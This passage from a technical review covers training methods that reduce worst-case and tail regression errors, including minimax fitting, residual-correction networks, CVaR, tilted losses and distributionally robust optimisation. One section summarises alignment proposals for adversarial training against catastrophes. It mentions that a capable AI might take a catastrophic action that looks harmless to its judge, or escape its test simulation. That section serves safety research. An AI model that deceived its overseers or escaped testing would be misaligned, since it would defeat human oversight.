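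Changing the loss without changing the data made almost no difference. One likely reason is that 100,000 random points are sparse in four dimensions, with only about 18 per dimension, so few of them fall where the error peaks. The smoothing may also have been too gentle. At γ = 10, an error of 0.4 has only about seven times as much influence on the fit, relative to small errors, as it would under squared error. Bemporad didn't train a network with ordinary MSE on the inputs that the search found, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the new loss, and most of it may have come from the data.

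The lower MSE in the last row is surprising for a method that is supposed to give up average accuracy. But Bemporad doesn't specify which inputs each MSE covers, so the comparison of maximum errors is more reliable. As expected, reducing the maximum error did not minimise the MSE in another test, on a bell-shaped function of two inputs.

A valid bound on the error can still be large. In a pendulum test, the network predicted the angle and speed 0.1 seconds ahead. The maximum error was 0.081 radians for the angle and 2.64 radians per second for the speed. The speed error is 5.67% in relative terms, but it is more than half of the highest starting speed in the test, 5 radians per second.

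Sometimes only one kind of error is dangerous. Bemporad also approximated an irregular region of permitted points with a simpler, convex region, which could leave out permitted points but had to exclude every forbidden one. The method trained a model to give negative outputs for permitted points, then searched for the lowest output at any forbidden point, which was −0.078 for a region with straight edges. It then accepted only points with outputs below that value, which excludes every forbidden point if the search was exact.

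All of these problems have few inputs. Bemporad acknowledges that global search scales poorly with the number of inputs, which may restrict the method to small problems unless a specialised search is available. Describing the positions of 100 atoms takes 300 numbers, so the general-purpose search would be impractical for most interatomic potentials.

### HiPreNets: training new networks on the residuals

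In *HiPreNets*, Mulle, Kang and Gong (2026) try to reduce both the average and the maximum error using a fixed dataset. They train a first network in the usual way, compute its residuals, and divide them by the largest absolute residual, e₀, so that they lie between −1 and 1. A second network learns to predict the scaled residuals. Its output, multiplied by e₀, corrects the first network's prediction. A third network learns the residuals that remain, and so on.

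If the second network's maximum error on the scaled residuals is ε, the corrected model has a maximum error of εe₀. Each stage helps as long as ε is below 1, the value that a network that always predicted zero would achieve. A network trained on MSE can have errors above 1 at a few points even while it improves the average. Mulle and colleagues give other reasons why a stage may fail. The residuals oscillate more at later stages, so a small network may be unable to fit them, and training may get stuck. The data may also miss the true maximum.

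Tests of the method used five physics formulas, with a million exact training examples for each. For the formula that gives the angle of a refracted ray of light, three small correction networks cut the RMSE from 0.00038 to 0.00008 and the maximum error from 0.038 to 0.0065. Making the later networks wider lowered the RMSE further, to 0.00003, but more than doubled the maximum error, to 0.015.

To emphasise large errors, Mulle and colleagues tried a weighted MSE for the correction networks. Each example has weight 1 + |r̂|, where r̂ is its scaled residual from the previous stage. The weights are mild, since the worst example counts only twice as much as one with no residual. The table shows the results on validation data.

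| Formula | RMSE, ordinary | RMSE, weighted | Maximum error, ordinary | Maximum error, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian density | 1.7 × 10⁻¹¹ | 9.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.3 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Gravitational force | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Gravitational energy | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Refraction angle | 3.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻² | 8.1 × 10⁻³ |
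| Combined amplitude of two waves | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻³ | 2.5 × 10⁻³ |

Only gravitational force shows the expected trade-off of a higher average error for a lower maximum error. Weighting lowered both errors for the Gaussian density and the refraction angle, and raised both for gravitational energy and the two waves. Mulle and colleagues suggest that the weighted networks may overfit to a few heavily weighted points. Chance probably also plays a part, because the study generally reports the best of only three random seeds.

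The paper also tests drawing the training examples for each new network at random, with probabilities proportional to the size of the current residuals. With ordinary MSE, this cut the maximum error for the refraction angle from 0.015 to 0.002. The paper concludes that sampling reduced both kinds of error for four of the five formulas. However, its tables show that the maximum error fell for only three formulas and rose for the two gravitational ones when the better loss with sampling is compared with the better loss without it.

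Another experiment shows how hard it is to measure a maximum by random testing. After training a model on the gravitational energy formula, Mulle and colleagues found the largest error among a million validation points and trained a small "patch" network on the points around it. They capped the patch's output at the size of that error because uncapped patches sometimes made corrections that were orders of magnitude too big. The patch cut the maximum error by 93% on the validation points, but by only 11% on a fresh million points from the same distribution.

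One fresh point in the same neighbourhood had an error nine times as large as any in the validation set, and the cap on the patch limited how much of that error it could remove. That point accounts for almost 90% of the MSE on the fresh data. Although the formula has only two inputs, a million random points missed the worst region. For the two-wave formula, the patch raised the maximum error on fresh data by almost half, because the worst error could occur in either of two distant corners and the patch covered only one. Generating 50,000 new points inside the patched area usually helped more, but that again requires access to the true function.

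Many of the largest errors were near the edge of the domain, so Mulle and colleagues also tried training on slightly wider ranges than the ones they tested. For test inputs between 1.1 and 4.9, training on 1 to 5 substantially reduced both the RMSE and the maximum error. For test inputs between 2 and 4, it raised the RMSE, probably because fewer training examples fell within the tested range. Unlike Bemporad's method, HiPreNets does not bound the error over the domain, but it can handle more input variables. The paper reports large reductions in RMSE and maximum error on a 20-dimensional power-system model.

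### When no exact answer is available

AI alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems act as people intend, have proposed a similar loop for failures that must never happen. *Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. The proposal assumes a judge, possibly a person, who can decide whether a record of what a system observed and did was catastrophic. The judge should count a failure only if the observations were plausible, meaning the system could reasonably be expected to handle them.

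Before each real use, a search looks for a situation in which the system would cause a catastrophe. If it finds one, that case is added to the training data with a penalty, and the search starts again. With an unlimited search and a competent learner, the search eventually finds no more catastrophes. But the number of possible situations grows exponentially. If a system receives 100 observations in a row and each can take ten values, there are 10¹⁰⁰ sequences to check. Christiano therefore suggested a form of adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, is trained to find catastrophic situations, and the first system is put to use once the adversary has failed a set number of times. He saw serious problems with this method and did not expect it to work on its own, but thought it could be combined with other techniques.

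In regression, the true function gives the size of the error at any input, which helps guide the search. Christiano's judge only answers yes or no, so a near miss gets the same answer as a safe result. The judge can also be wrong, because a capable system might take a catastrophic action that looks harmless to a person. Christiano proposes using a team of people and AI systems that is more competent than the system in training. The domain is also harder to define, because someone has to judge which situations are plausible, whereas in regression an engineer can state a range for each input. And when the adversary fails to find a catastrophe, no equivalent of the Lipschitz argument limits what it might have missed.

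Christiano also assumes that some way of behaving avoids catastrophe in every situation. One commenter on the post objected that this can't be true if the judge looks only at outcomes and the environment can do anything, since some environments cause catastrophe whatever the system does. For the assumption to hold, the judge would have to consider whether the system's actions were at fault, or the environment would have to be limited in what it can do.

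*Online Learning 2: Bandit learning with catastrophes* describes a proposal by Jessica Taylor for finding catastrophic inputs with fewer samples. A learner chooses among several options, such as different trained models, and rejects any that carry more than a tiny risk of catastrophe. If catastrophic inputs are rare, estimating this risk by random testing takes an enormous number of samples. The learner instead draws test inputs according to a guess about where catastrophes are likely. It then weights each catastrophe it finds by the ratio of that input's probability in real use to its probability under the guess, so that testing dangerous inputs more often doesn't exaggerate the risk.

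The reduction in samples depends on how good the guess is. If the guess gives every input at least 1/a of its probability among true catastrophes, the number of samples depends on a instead of on the reciprocal of the tolerated risk. With a = 100, a tolerated risk of one in a million, rewards of at most 1 and a permitted shortfall in reward of 0.1, the formulas in *Online Learning 2* imply about 80 million times fewer samples. The post concedes that making a guess that satisfies this condition for every option and every input may be very difficult. The method also requires that failures during testing do no harm, which would not hold if the system could escape its simulation.

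## Minimising the average of the worst errors

A minimax fit depends on only a few data points, and it does not penalise errors below the maximum. A milder objective is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), which is the average loss over the worst cases, such as the worst 5%. CVaR equals the ordinary average loss when all cases are included and the maximum loss when only the single worst case is. Changing the fraction of cases included therefore covers the whole range from MSE training to minimax regression.

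The idea comes from finance, where it helps banks and insurers decide how much money to hold against future losses. In *Risk-Adaptive Approaches to Stochastic Optimization*, Royset (2024) traces how it spread to engineering and machine learning. The quantity is also called expected shortfall, average value at risk and superquantile, a name that avoids the financial vocabulary.

### Quantiles and CVaR

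The loss on a case is usually its squared or absolute error. For a level α between 0 and 1, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average loss over the worst fraction 1 − α of cases, which are those with losses above the α-quantile. With 1,000 cases and α = 0.95, the α-quantile is the 950th smallest loss and CVaR is the average of the 50 largest.

When the worst 1 − α of cases is not a whole number of cases, one case gets partial weight. For example, the worst 30% of five cases is one and a half cases, so the largest loss gets full weight and the second largest gets half weight.

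CVaR is never below the quantile and can be far above it. Royset gives the example of earthquake damage around Vancouver over 50 years, using 100,000 possible outcomes. The 90% quantile is 4.39 billion Canadian dollars, but the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is 28.92 billion, and the largest is 373 billion. Someone who looked only at the quantile might conclude that the region is fairly resilient.

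### A formula with one extra variable

CVaR looks awkward to minimise, because the set of worst cases changes whenever the model does. In 2000, R. T. Rockafellar and S. Uryasev published a formula that makes it unnecessary to identify them:

CVaR = min over η of { η + E[max(L − η, 0)]/(1 − α) }.

To see why it works, take N equally likely cases and let k be the number of worst cases, so that 1 − α = k/N. The expression in braces becomes

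F(η) = η + (1/k) Σᵢ max(Lᵢ − η, 0).

Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and reduces the second term by 1/k of that amount for every loss above η. So F falls while more than k losses are above η and rises once fewer than k are. At the minimum, η separates the k largest losses from the rest. The sum is then the total of those k losses minus kη, so F is their average.

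In the five-value example, the constant 2 has squared errors of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 64. With k = 2, F is 40 at η = 0, 34 at η = 4 and 37 at η = 10. The minimum is 34, which is the average of 64 and 4.

Training can now minimise over the model's parameters θ and the threshold η at the same time:

minimise η + (1/k) Σᵢ max(Lᵢ(θ) − η, 0).

This is a sum over examples, as in ordinary training, and minimising it also gives the quantile, which is the best η. If the model is linear and the loss is the absolute error, the problem is again a linear program, with one extra variable zᵢ per example that must be at least zero and at least |rᵢ| − η. With k = 1, the solution is the minimax fit.

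### Why CVaR is easier to minimise than a quantile

Users often want 95% of errors to be below a certain size, and minimising the 95% quantile targets this directly. One problem is that a quantile ignores how large the losses beyond it are. For the five values, predicting the constant 0 makes the 80% quantile of the error zero, the best possible. The fifth error is 10, and the quantile would still be zero if that error were 10,000.

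A quantile can also have several local minima, where a search may get stuck. Royset illustrates this with two independent investments, each of which loses $2 per dollar invested with probability 0.1 and earns $1 with probability 0.9. Putting all the money into either one gives a 90% quantile of −1, a gain of $1, because the 10% chance of a loss falls just beyond the quantile. Splitting the money evenly raises the quantile to a loss of 50 cents, so minimising the quantile puts all the money into one investment.

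Minimising CVaR leads to the even split. With all the money in one investment, the average of the worst 10% of outcomes is a loss of $2. Both investments fail together only 1% of the time, so splitting the money evenly reduces this average loss to 65 cents. As the share in the first investment goes from 0 to 1, CVaR falls steadily to its minimum at one half and then rises.

If each case's loss is convex in the model's parameters, the average of the k largest losses is convex too, so any local minimum is also a global one. This is because the average of the k largest losses is the maximum of the averages over all sets of k cases. Each of those averages is convex, and the maximum of convex functions is convex. Linear models with squared or absolute error have convex losses. Neural networks don't, but their MSE isn't convex either.

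### From the mean to the midpoint

Averaging the squared errors over fewer and fewer of the five cases moves the best constant from the mean to the midpoint.

| Worst cases averaged | Best constant | Maximum error | MSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 4 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 16.25 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 17.78 |
| 2 | 5 | 5 | 25 |

For any constant below 5, the k worst cases are the 10 and k − 1 of the zeros. The constant with the lowest average squared error on those cases is their mean, 10/k. The best constant for k = 1 is 5, the same as for k = 2, because above 5 the zeros have the largest errors. As before, the first reductions in the maximum error add the least to the MSE.

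The choice of loss also matters. With absolute errors, the average over the worst three cases is (10 − c + 2c)/3, which is lowest at c = 0, the median. The median is also the best constant when the average covers four or all five cases. With two cases, every constant from 0 to 5 does equally well. An engineer who replaces the mean absolute error with its CVaR may therefore see no change until the average covers quite a small share of the cases.

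### Training on the worst cases

*Superquantiles at Work*, by Laguel, Pillutla and colleagues (2022), gives a direct way to compute CVaR and its gradient. Each training step goes as follows:

1. Compute the loss on every training example.
2. Find the α-quantile of these losses. A selection algorithm can do this without sorting the whole list, in time proportional to the number of examples.
3. Average the gradients of the examples above the quantile, with a partial contribution from any example exactly at it.
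4. Move the parameters in the direction that lowers this average, and repeat.

The gradient jumps whenever an example crosses the threshold, which can cause problems for methods that assume a smooth objective. *First-Order Optimization for Superquantile-Based Supervised Learning* (Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui, 2020) smooths out the jumps by changing how the examples are weighted. In plain CVaR, each of the k worst examples has weight 1/k and the rest have weight 0. The smoothed version adds a penalty, with strength μ, for unequal weights. An example's weight then rises gradually from 0 to 1/k as its loss crosses a band of width μ/k around the threshold.

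The jumps return if μ is very small. If μ is very large, all examples have equal weight and the method minimises the average again. *Superquantile-based learning*, by Laguel, Malick and Harchaoui (2022), shows both effects in a credit-scoring task with α = 0.99. The optimiser failed when μ was below about 0.001, and the result was close to that of ordinary training when μ was above about 1,000. These limits do not carry over to other problems, because the width of the band depends on k and its effect depends on the scale of the losses. The 2020 experiments used μ = 1,000, which makes the band only 1 unit wide when k is 1,000.

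Royset describes another option: smoothing the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula itself by replacing max(x, 0) with (1/s) log(1 + exp(sx)), where s is a positive number. The two functions differ by at most 0.69/s, so a larger s gives a closer approximation with a sharper bend.

### Why small batches cause trouble

Neural-network training usually computes the loss on a small random batch at each step, because the average gradient over a batch is an unbiased estimate of the average over all the data. But the gradient of CVaR over a batch is a biased estimate of its gradient over all the data.

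Suppose one case in 100 has a loss of 100 and the others have none. CVaR at α = 0.99 is then 100. In a batch of 10, the worst 1% is a tenth of a case, so the estimate is the largest loss in the batch. Only 9.6% of batches contain the bad case, so the estimate averages 9.6. In the other batches, the training step uses an example that is not among the worst 1%. With a batch of one, the estimate is that example's loss, so training minimises the ordinary average.

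The bias is always downwards, because each batch has its own best value of η, and the average of these separate minima can't be higher than the minimum for a single shared η.

Keeping one η for all batches removes the bias, since the joint objective is an ordinary sum over examples. But only examples with losses above η contribute a gradient for the model's parameters, so the computation spent on the others is wasted. At α = 0.99, a batch of 100 contains one example above η on average, and about 37% of batches contain none. The objective also multiplies the gradients of these examples by 100, so the steps are very noisy. Royset mentions larger batches and a lower η as partial remedies. Curi and colleagues (2020) propose a method that learns to draw difficult examples more often.

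Laguel and colleagues compared batch training with a method that used all the data at each step, on a handwritten-digit classification task with α = 0.8. Batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 all ended at slightly worse objective values than the full-data method, and took many more passes through the data to get close to its result. They attribute the remaining gap to bias, but noise in the steps may also have contributed, because bias should shrink as batches grow and the three batch sizes did about equally well. They recommend full-data methods for small and medium-sized datasets.

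### Experiments on regression

The 2020 paper by Laguel and colleagues includes an early test on 10,000 synthetic training points, each with 40 inputs. The target is a linear function of the inputs plus noise. The noise is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for 80% of the points, and Laplace centred on 10 for the other 20%. The table gives squared errors on 2,000 test points.

| Training objective | Mean | Median | 90% quantile |
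|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 16.45 | 5.55 | 60.2 |
| CVaR, worst 50% | 18.75 | 13.9 | 41.2 |
| CVaR, worst 30% | 22.3 | 20.7 | 36.6 |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 23.7 | 22.5 | 37.7 |

Training on the worst 30% cut the 90% quantile of the error from 7.8 to 6.0, but raised the RMSE from 4.1 to 4.7 and the median error from 2.4 to 4.5.

This is the five-value example with some scatter added, since four-fifths of the noise is near 0 and one-fifth is near 10. The inputs contain no information about which points have the extra 10, so a better model could not have predicted it. CVaR moves all the predictions towards the minority, which helps only if those cases are genuine.

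The same paper also tests a linear model on real data. The model uses ten features to predict the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting. The dataset covers 21,263 materials, and the table shows the errors on the 20% held back for testing.

| Training objective | Mean | 90% quantile | 95% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 16.5 | 35.8 | 42.7 | 55.7 |
| CVaR, worst 20% | 17.4 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 53.8 |
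| CVaR, worst 10% | 18.1 | 35.6 | 41.0 | 53.6 |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 18.9 | 36.5 | 41.4 | 53.6 |

The gains are modest. Training on the worst 20% raised the mean error by 5% and lowered the 95% and 99% quantiles by 3–4%. Training on the worst 5% nearly tripled the increase in mean error, barely lowered the 99% quantile any further, and made the 90% quantile worse than under MSE training.

In a synthetic example in *Superquantiles at Work*, 80% of the points follow one noisy quadratic curve and 20% follow another, and a single quadratic curve has to fit both groups. Minimising the average of the worst 10% of errors instead of the MSE raised the mean error from 7.23 to 10.62 and cut the 95% quantile from 24.00 to 17.83. The average error on the minority fell from 17.76 to 13.62, but on the majority it more than doubled, from 4.59 to 9.88. Laguel and colleagues assume that someone has already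 removed faulty records, so that the extreme data are relevant.

The 2022 software paper *Superquantile-based learning* repeats the comparison on three public datasets using ridge regression, which is linear regression with a penalty on large coefficients. On a computer-performance dataset, the 90% quantile of the test loss fell sharply as the share of worst errors used in training shrank, while the average loss rose. The pattern was similar for data on abalone, a shellfish, but not for Boston house prices, where training on the worst 5% or 1% did not lower the 90% quantile.

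Laguel and colleagues take this as a warning against very high values of α, which limit training to a tiny fraction of the data. The Boston dataset has only 506 houses, so the worst 1% of the training set is about four of them. The 90% quantile is also a slightly unfair measure for these settings, since a model trained on the worst 1% has no particular reason to do well on it. Laguel and colleagues suggest choosing α by cross-validation, which means trying several values and comparing a measure of the tail on held-out parts of the training data.

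All the regression models in these experiments are linear in their coefficients, and the tables report quantiles instead of maximum errors. The experiments are good evidence that CVaR can reduce tail errors in exchange for a higher average error, but much weaker evidence about how good that trade-off would be for a large neural network.

### Tilted losses

CVaR has a sharp cut-off between the cases that count and those that don't. A tilted loss instead gives every case some weight and increases the weight smoothly with the loss. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2023), in *On Tilted Losses in Machine Learning*, define it as

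R(t) = (1/t) log[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp(tLᵢ) ],

where the tilt t is any number except zero. In the gradient of R(t), each example has a weight proportional to exp(tLᵢ). With t = 0.1, a case with a loss of 64 has about 400 times the weight of a case with a loss of 4.

As t approaches zero, R(t) approaches the mean loss. For small t, it is approximately the mean plus t/2 times the variance of the losses, so a slight positive tilt penalises uneven performance. As t grows, R(t) approaches the maximum loss from below and is never more than log(N)/t away from it. Bemporad's smoothed maximum uses the same kind of exponential but sums the terms. The tilted loss averages them, which is why it approaches the mean at zero tilt.

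A negative tilt instead gives the largest losses the least weight, and as t goes to minus infinity, R(t) approaches the smallest loss in the dataset. A positive tilt is therefore "robust" in the sense used in robust optimisation, while a negative tilt is "robust" in the sense used in robust statistics.

For the five values with squared errors, the best constant is 2.8 at a tilt of 0.01, 4.4 at 0.1 and 4.93 at 1, which is close to the midpoint. It is 1.0 at a tilt of −0.01 and almost exactly 0 at −0.1, where there is also a second local minimum near 10, as there was with the β-divergence.

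Li and colleagues show that a positive tilt preserves convexity, which a negative tilt can destroy. As a positive tilt t increases, the gradient changes more abruptly, so training needs smaller steps. In their experiments, training with tilted losses took at most two to three times as long as ordinary training.

The right tilt, like Bemporad's γ, depends on the target's units. CVaR is easier to set because "the worst 5%" means the same thing in any units.

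Heavy positive tilts can also prevent the tilted loss from converging as the training set grows. If the residuals are Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the loss L is the squared error, the expected value of exp(tL) is infinite once t reaches 1/(2σ²), which is 0.5 when σ = 1. The few largest residuals then dominate the tilted loss on the training set. CVaR only requires the mean loss to be finite.

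For negative tilts, *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (Aminian, Asadi and colleagues, 2025) bounds the gap between the tilted loss on n training examples and the true average loss on new data. The losses can be unbounded, but their moment of order 1 + ε must be finite for some ε between 0 and 1. The gap then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−ε/(1+ε)), provided that the tilt moves towards zero at a suitable rate as n grows. If the second moment is finite, ε is 1 and the rate is 1/√n.

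When outliers contaminate the training data, the bound gains a term that falls as the negative tilt gets stronger, while other terms rise. The best tilt is therefore somewhere in between, and Aminian and colleagues use the bound to estimate it. They tested this on a classification task with 1,000 training examples, to which they added 350 Gaussian outliers. Ordinary training had an average loss of 0.30 on clean data. The tilt estimated from the bound reduced this to 0.20, and the best tilt found by direct search reduced it to 0.16. The results support negative tilt as a defence against bad data, but provide no guarantee for the positive tilts that suppress large errors.

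*Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) addresses the batch problem for a model that learns from a stream of data, one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm and the exponential cancel and R(t) equals L, so the tilt has no effect. The paper drops the logarithm and minimises exp(tL)/t, which multiplies each example's ordinary gradient by exp(tL). This does not change which model is best on the full dataset, because taking the logarithm of the average preserves the ranking of the models.

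One test of the method fitted a line to a stream of points, 90% of which were scattered around y = 0.52x − 2, while the rest were 4 units higher. With a tilt of t = −0.5, the fitted line stayed close to the main group. With t = 0.5, it settled between the two groups. The positive tilt needed a learning rate, which sets the size of each step, 100 times smaller than the one for ordinary training. With a larger rate, a single outlier could move the line much too far, because an error of 4 has a squared error of 16, and exp(0.5 × 16) is about 3,000. Ordinary tilted training avoids this problem because its weights sum to 1. The line had only two parameters, and the problem may be worse in a large network whose early errors are big.

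### Superquantile regression

In statistics, "superquantile regression" usually means estimating the upper tail of the target, not minimising the CVaR of the errors, even though superquantile is another name for CVaR. For example, an engineer designing a mast might use it to estimate the average of the highest 5% of loads at each wind speed. The prediction is then deliberately well above the typical load. If the loads at a given wind speed are Gaussian with standard deviation σ, it is about 2.06σ above their mean.

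For the five values, with the worst share set to 20%, minimising the CVaR of the squared errors gives 5, the midpoint of the values. Superquantile regression gives 10, the average of the highest fifth of the values.

A related method, quantile regression, estimates a quantile of the target by penalising underestimates and overestimates at different rates. For the 95% quantile, an underestimate is penalised 19 times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size. Royset notes that no such penalty on individual errors can make the superquantile the best prediction, so superquantile regression can't be ordinary training with a different loss. For a linear model, it can instead first choose the slopes so that the upper tail of the differences between the target and the model's output without its intercept is as close as possible to their mean. It then sets the intercept to the CVaR of those differences.

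Royset warns that the literature does not always separate the two methods. The example with two quadratic curves in *Superquantiles at Work* is headed "Superquantile regression", although it minimises the CVaR of the squared errors. A reader can tell which method a paper uses by checking whether it averages the largest errors or the largest values of the target.

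## Guarding against a set of possible data or distributions

Minimax regression and CVaR training are special cases of a more general problem. The modeller first decides which possibilities to guard against, and these form the uncertainty set U. The problem is then to find

min over θ of max over u in U of L(θ, u),

where L(θ, u) is the loss of the model with parameters θ if possibility u turns out to be true. The inner maximum is the worst loss a given model could suffer, and the outer minimum picks the model for which that worst loss is smallest. If U is the list of training examples and the loss is the absolute error, this is minimax regression. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the formulation to a 1973 paper by Soyster, which attracted little interest until the late 1990s.

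The set can also contain altered inputs, different weightings of the data, or possible values of a missing input. The choice of set matters because protecting against one kind of change may not protect against another.

### Errors in the inputs

Suppose a model predicts y as βx, with a single slope β. The training data have inputs 1, 2, 2 and 4 and outcomes 4, 5, 2 and 8. Least squares gives a slope of 2, with residuals of 2, 1, −2 and 0 and an RMSE of 1.5.

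Now suppose the recorded inputs may be wrong. The true inputs are x + δ, where the errors δ have a root mean square of at most ρ. Each residual r becomes r − βδ. By the triangle inequality, the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, so the new RMSE is at most RMSE + ρ|β|. An imagined opponent can reach this limit by making the input errors proportional to the residuals, with the sign that makes every residual larger. Therefore

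worst-case RMSE = RMSE + ρ|β|.

With ρ = 1.5 and a slope of 2, the opponent shifts the inputs by −2, −1, 2 and 0. This triples every residual and raises the RMSE to 4.5, as the formula predicts. So guarding against input errors amounts to ordinary fitting with a penalty on the slope, which statisticians call regularisation. The best slope depends on ρ:

| ρ | Best slope | RMSE on recorded data | Worst-case RMSE | Worst-case RMSE with slope 2 |
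|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.83 | 1.56 | 2.84 | 2.90 |
| 1.5 | 1.55 | 1.88 | 4.20 | 4.50 |
| 2 | 1.20 | 2.50 | 4.90 | 5.50 |

Once ρ reaches about 2.4, the best slope is zero, because the opponent can then shift the inputs until they are useless for predicting the outcomes.

The argument extends to many inputs, and the shape of the uncertainty set determines the penalty. El Ghaoui and Lebret (1997), in *Robust Solutions to Least-Squares Problems with Uncertain Data*, studied worst-case least squares with bounded errors in the data. If the set limits the total size of the input errors, the penalty is proportional to the length of the coefficient vector, √(Σβⱼ²). They interpret the method as Tikhonov regularisation, known in statistics as ridge regression, with the advantage that the size of the data errors determines the penalty's strength.

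*Robust Regression and Lasso* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) instead limits the errors in each input variable separately. If cⱼ is the limit for variable j, the penalty is Σcⱼ|βⱼ|. As in the proof for one input, the triangle inequality gives the upper bound, and the opponent reaches it by shifting every variable in proportion to the residuals. With equal limits, this is the penalty used in the Lasso, a method that sets some coefficients to exactly zero. Xu and colleagues attribute the zeros to robustness, because a variable keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it is relevant under every allowed perturbation.

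The equivalence does not hold for every set, and Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014) worked out when it fails in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*. Suppose every number in the input table can be off by up to λ independently. Each error |r| can then grow by λΣ|βⱼ| before squaring, much as in Okuno's pessimistic approach. For squared-error loss, no fixed penalty reproduces this. The nearest Lasso-type penalties have strengths between λ and λ√N, which differ by a factor of 100 when there are 10,000 examples. They also show that when the equivalence fails, the robust problem and the penalised one may have no solution in common, whatever the penalty's strength.

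For the maximum error, the equivalence is exact. If the inputs of each example can move by up to λ, every error can grow by λ‖β‖, including the largest. The worst-case maximum error is therefore the maximum error on the recorded data plus λ‖β‖.

These methods reduce extreme errors only when the inputs are wrong. In the four-point example, lowering the slope from 2 to 1.55 raises the maximum error on the recorded data from 2 to 2.45. If the opponent uses the whole budget on one input, shifting it by up to 3, the same change lowers the largest possible error from 8 to 7.1.

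Neural networks have no such simple penalty. The usual substitute is adversarial training, which searches at each step for small changes to the inputs that increase the loss, then trains on the changed inputs. *Holistic Robust Data-Driven Decisions* (Bennouna and Van Parys, 2022) notes that the true worst case can be hard to compute, although approximations exist, and cites evidence that adversarially trained networks overfit more than ordinary ones.

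### Changing the weights of the data

In distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), the uncertainty set contains probability distributions, and the loss is an average:

min over θ of max over Q in U of E_Q[L(θ)].

Many papers call this kind of set an ambiguity set. Kuhn and colleagues present distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) as a compromise between ordinary training and plain robust optimisation. Ordinary training treats the observed distribution as exactly correct, while plain robust optimisation ignores probabilities and considers only the worst case, which can make it too cautious. They credit the approach to Herbert Scarf, who in 1958 studied how much stock a newsvendor should order if only the mean and variance of demand are known.

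The simplest sets keep the training examples and change only their weights. If example i has weight qᵢ instead of 1/N, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the change as Σqᵢ log(Nqᵢ). It is zero for equal weights and grows as they become more uneven. The opponent may choose any weights whose divergence is at most a fixed radius.

Suppose a model must predict a single constant for the five values 0, 0, 0, 0 and 10, with squared error. The opponent raises the weight of the 10 as far as the radius allows. The best constant is the resulting weighted mean, until that mean reaches the midpoint, 5. For any larger radius, the best constant stays at 5.

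| KL radius | Weight of the 10 | Best constant | MSE | Maximum error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 2 | 16 | 8 |
| 0.028 | 0.3 | 3 | 17 | 7 |
| 0.105 | 0.4 | 4 | 20 | 6 |
| 0.223 | 0.5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |

A larger radius has no further effect, because all five errors are equal at the midpoint, so the weights no longer matter. In general, the opponent's best weights are proportional to exp(tLᵢ) for some t, which are the weights of a tilted loss. Setting a KL radius is therefore another way of choosing the tilt.

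CVaR comes from a different limit on the weights. Suppose no example may have a weight above 1/k. For any allowed weights and any threshold η,

ΣqᵢLᵢ = η + Σqᵢ(Lᵢ − η) ≤ η + (1/k) Σ max(Lᵢ − η, 0).

The equality holds because the weights sum to 1. The inequality holds because dropping the negative terms and raising the other weights to 1/k never lowers the sum. The right-hand side is the Rockafellar–Uryasev expression, whose minimum over η is the CVaR of the worst k cases, so no allowed weighting gives an average loss above the CVaR. Putting weight 1/k on each of the k largest losses gives exactly the CVaR, so the CVaR is the maximum.

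CVaR at α = 0.95 is the highest average loss that reweighting the examples can produce when no example may count more than 20 times as much as usual. So any group making up at least 5% of the data has an average loss no higher than the CVaR, even if nobody identified the group in advance. The guarantee covers the data used to compute the CVaR, but new data may differ.

### Moving the data

Wasserstein sets can include distributions with values that are missing from the data, which new weights can't add. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one into the other. If all five values shift by 0.01, the Wasserstein distance is 0.01, but the KL divergence is infinite because the old and new values don't overlap.

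*Data-driven Distributionally Robust Optimization Using the Wasserstein Metric* (2015) similarly shows that if the true distribution is continuous, the KL set it uses around the sample cannot contain that distribution, while a large enough Wasserstein set can. However, Bennouna and Van Parys show that with clean data, the worst-case loss over a suitable KL set is still very likely to be at least as high as the true average loss. In their analysis, KL sets protect efficiently against sampling error, while Wasserstein sets protect efficiently against certain kinds of noise in the recorded values. More data reduces the sampling error but not the noise. Because neither set protects efficiently against both, they propose a new one that combines the KL divergence with the Lévy–Prokhorov metric.

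The four-point example used a Wasserstein set that measures distance by the root mean square and allows only the inputs to move. If the same kind of set instead lets the opponent move the five outcomes by a root mean square of up to ρ, the worst-case RMSE of every constant is its original RMSE plus ρ. So the best constant is still 2, and its error on the 10 is still 8. This set protects against small errors in all the values, but protecting against a rare but genuine 10 requires a set that can give the 10 more weight.

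### Stable regression

Modellers usually split their data at random into a training set and a validation set, which they use to choose settings such as the strength of a penalty. Bertsimas and Paskov (2020), in *Stable Regression*, propose training on the hardest subset instead. For a linear model, they solve

min over β of max over subsets of size k of Σ|rᵢ| + λ × penalty(β),

where the sum runs over the examples in the subset. The hardest subset consists of the k largest errors, so this is k times the CVaR of the absolute errors, plus a penalty. With a Lasso penalty it is still a linear program, and with a ridge penalty it is a quadratic program. Standard software can solve both.

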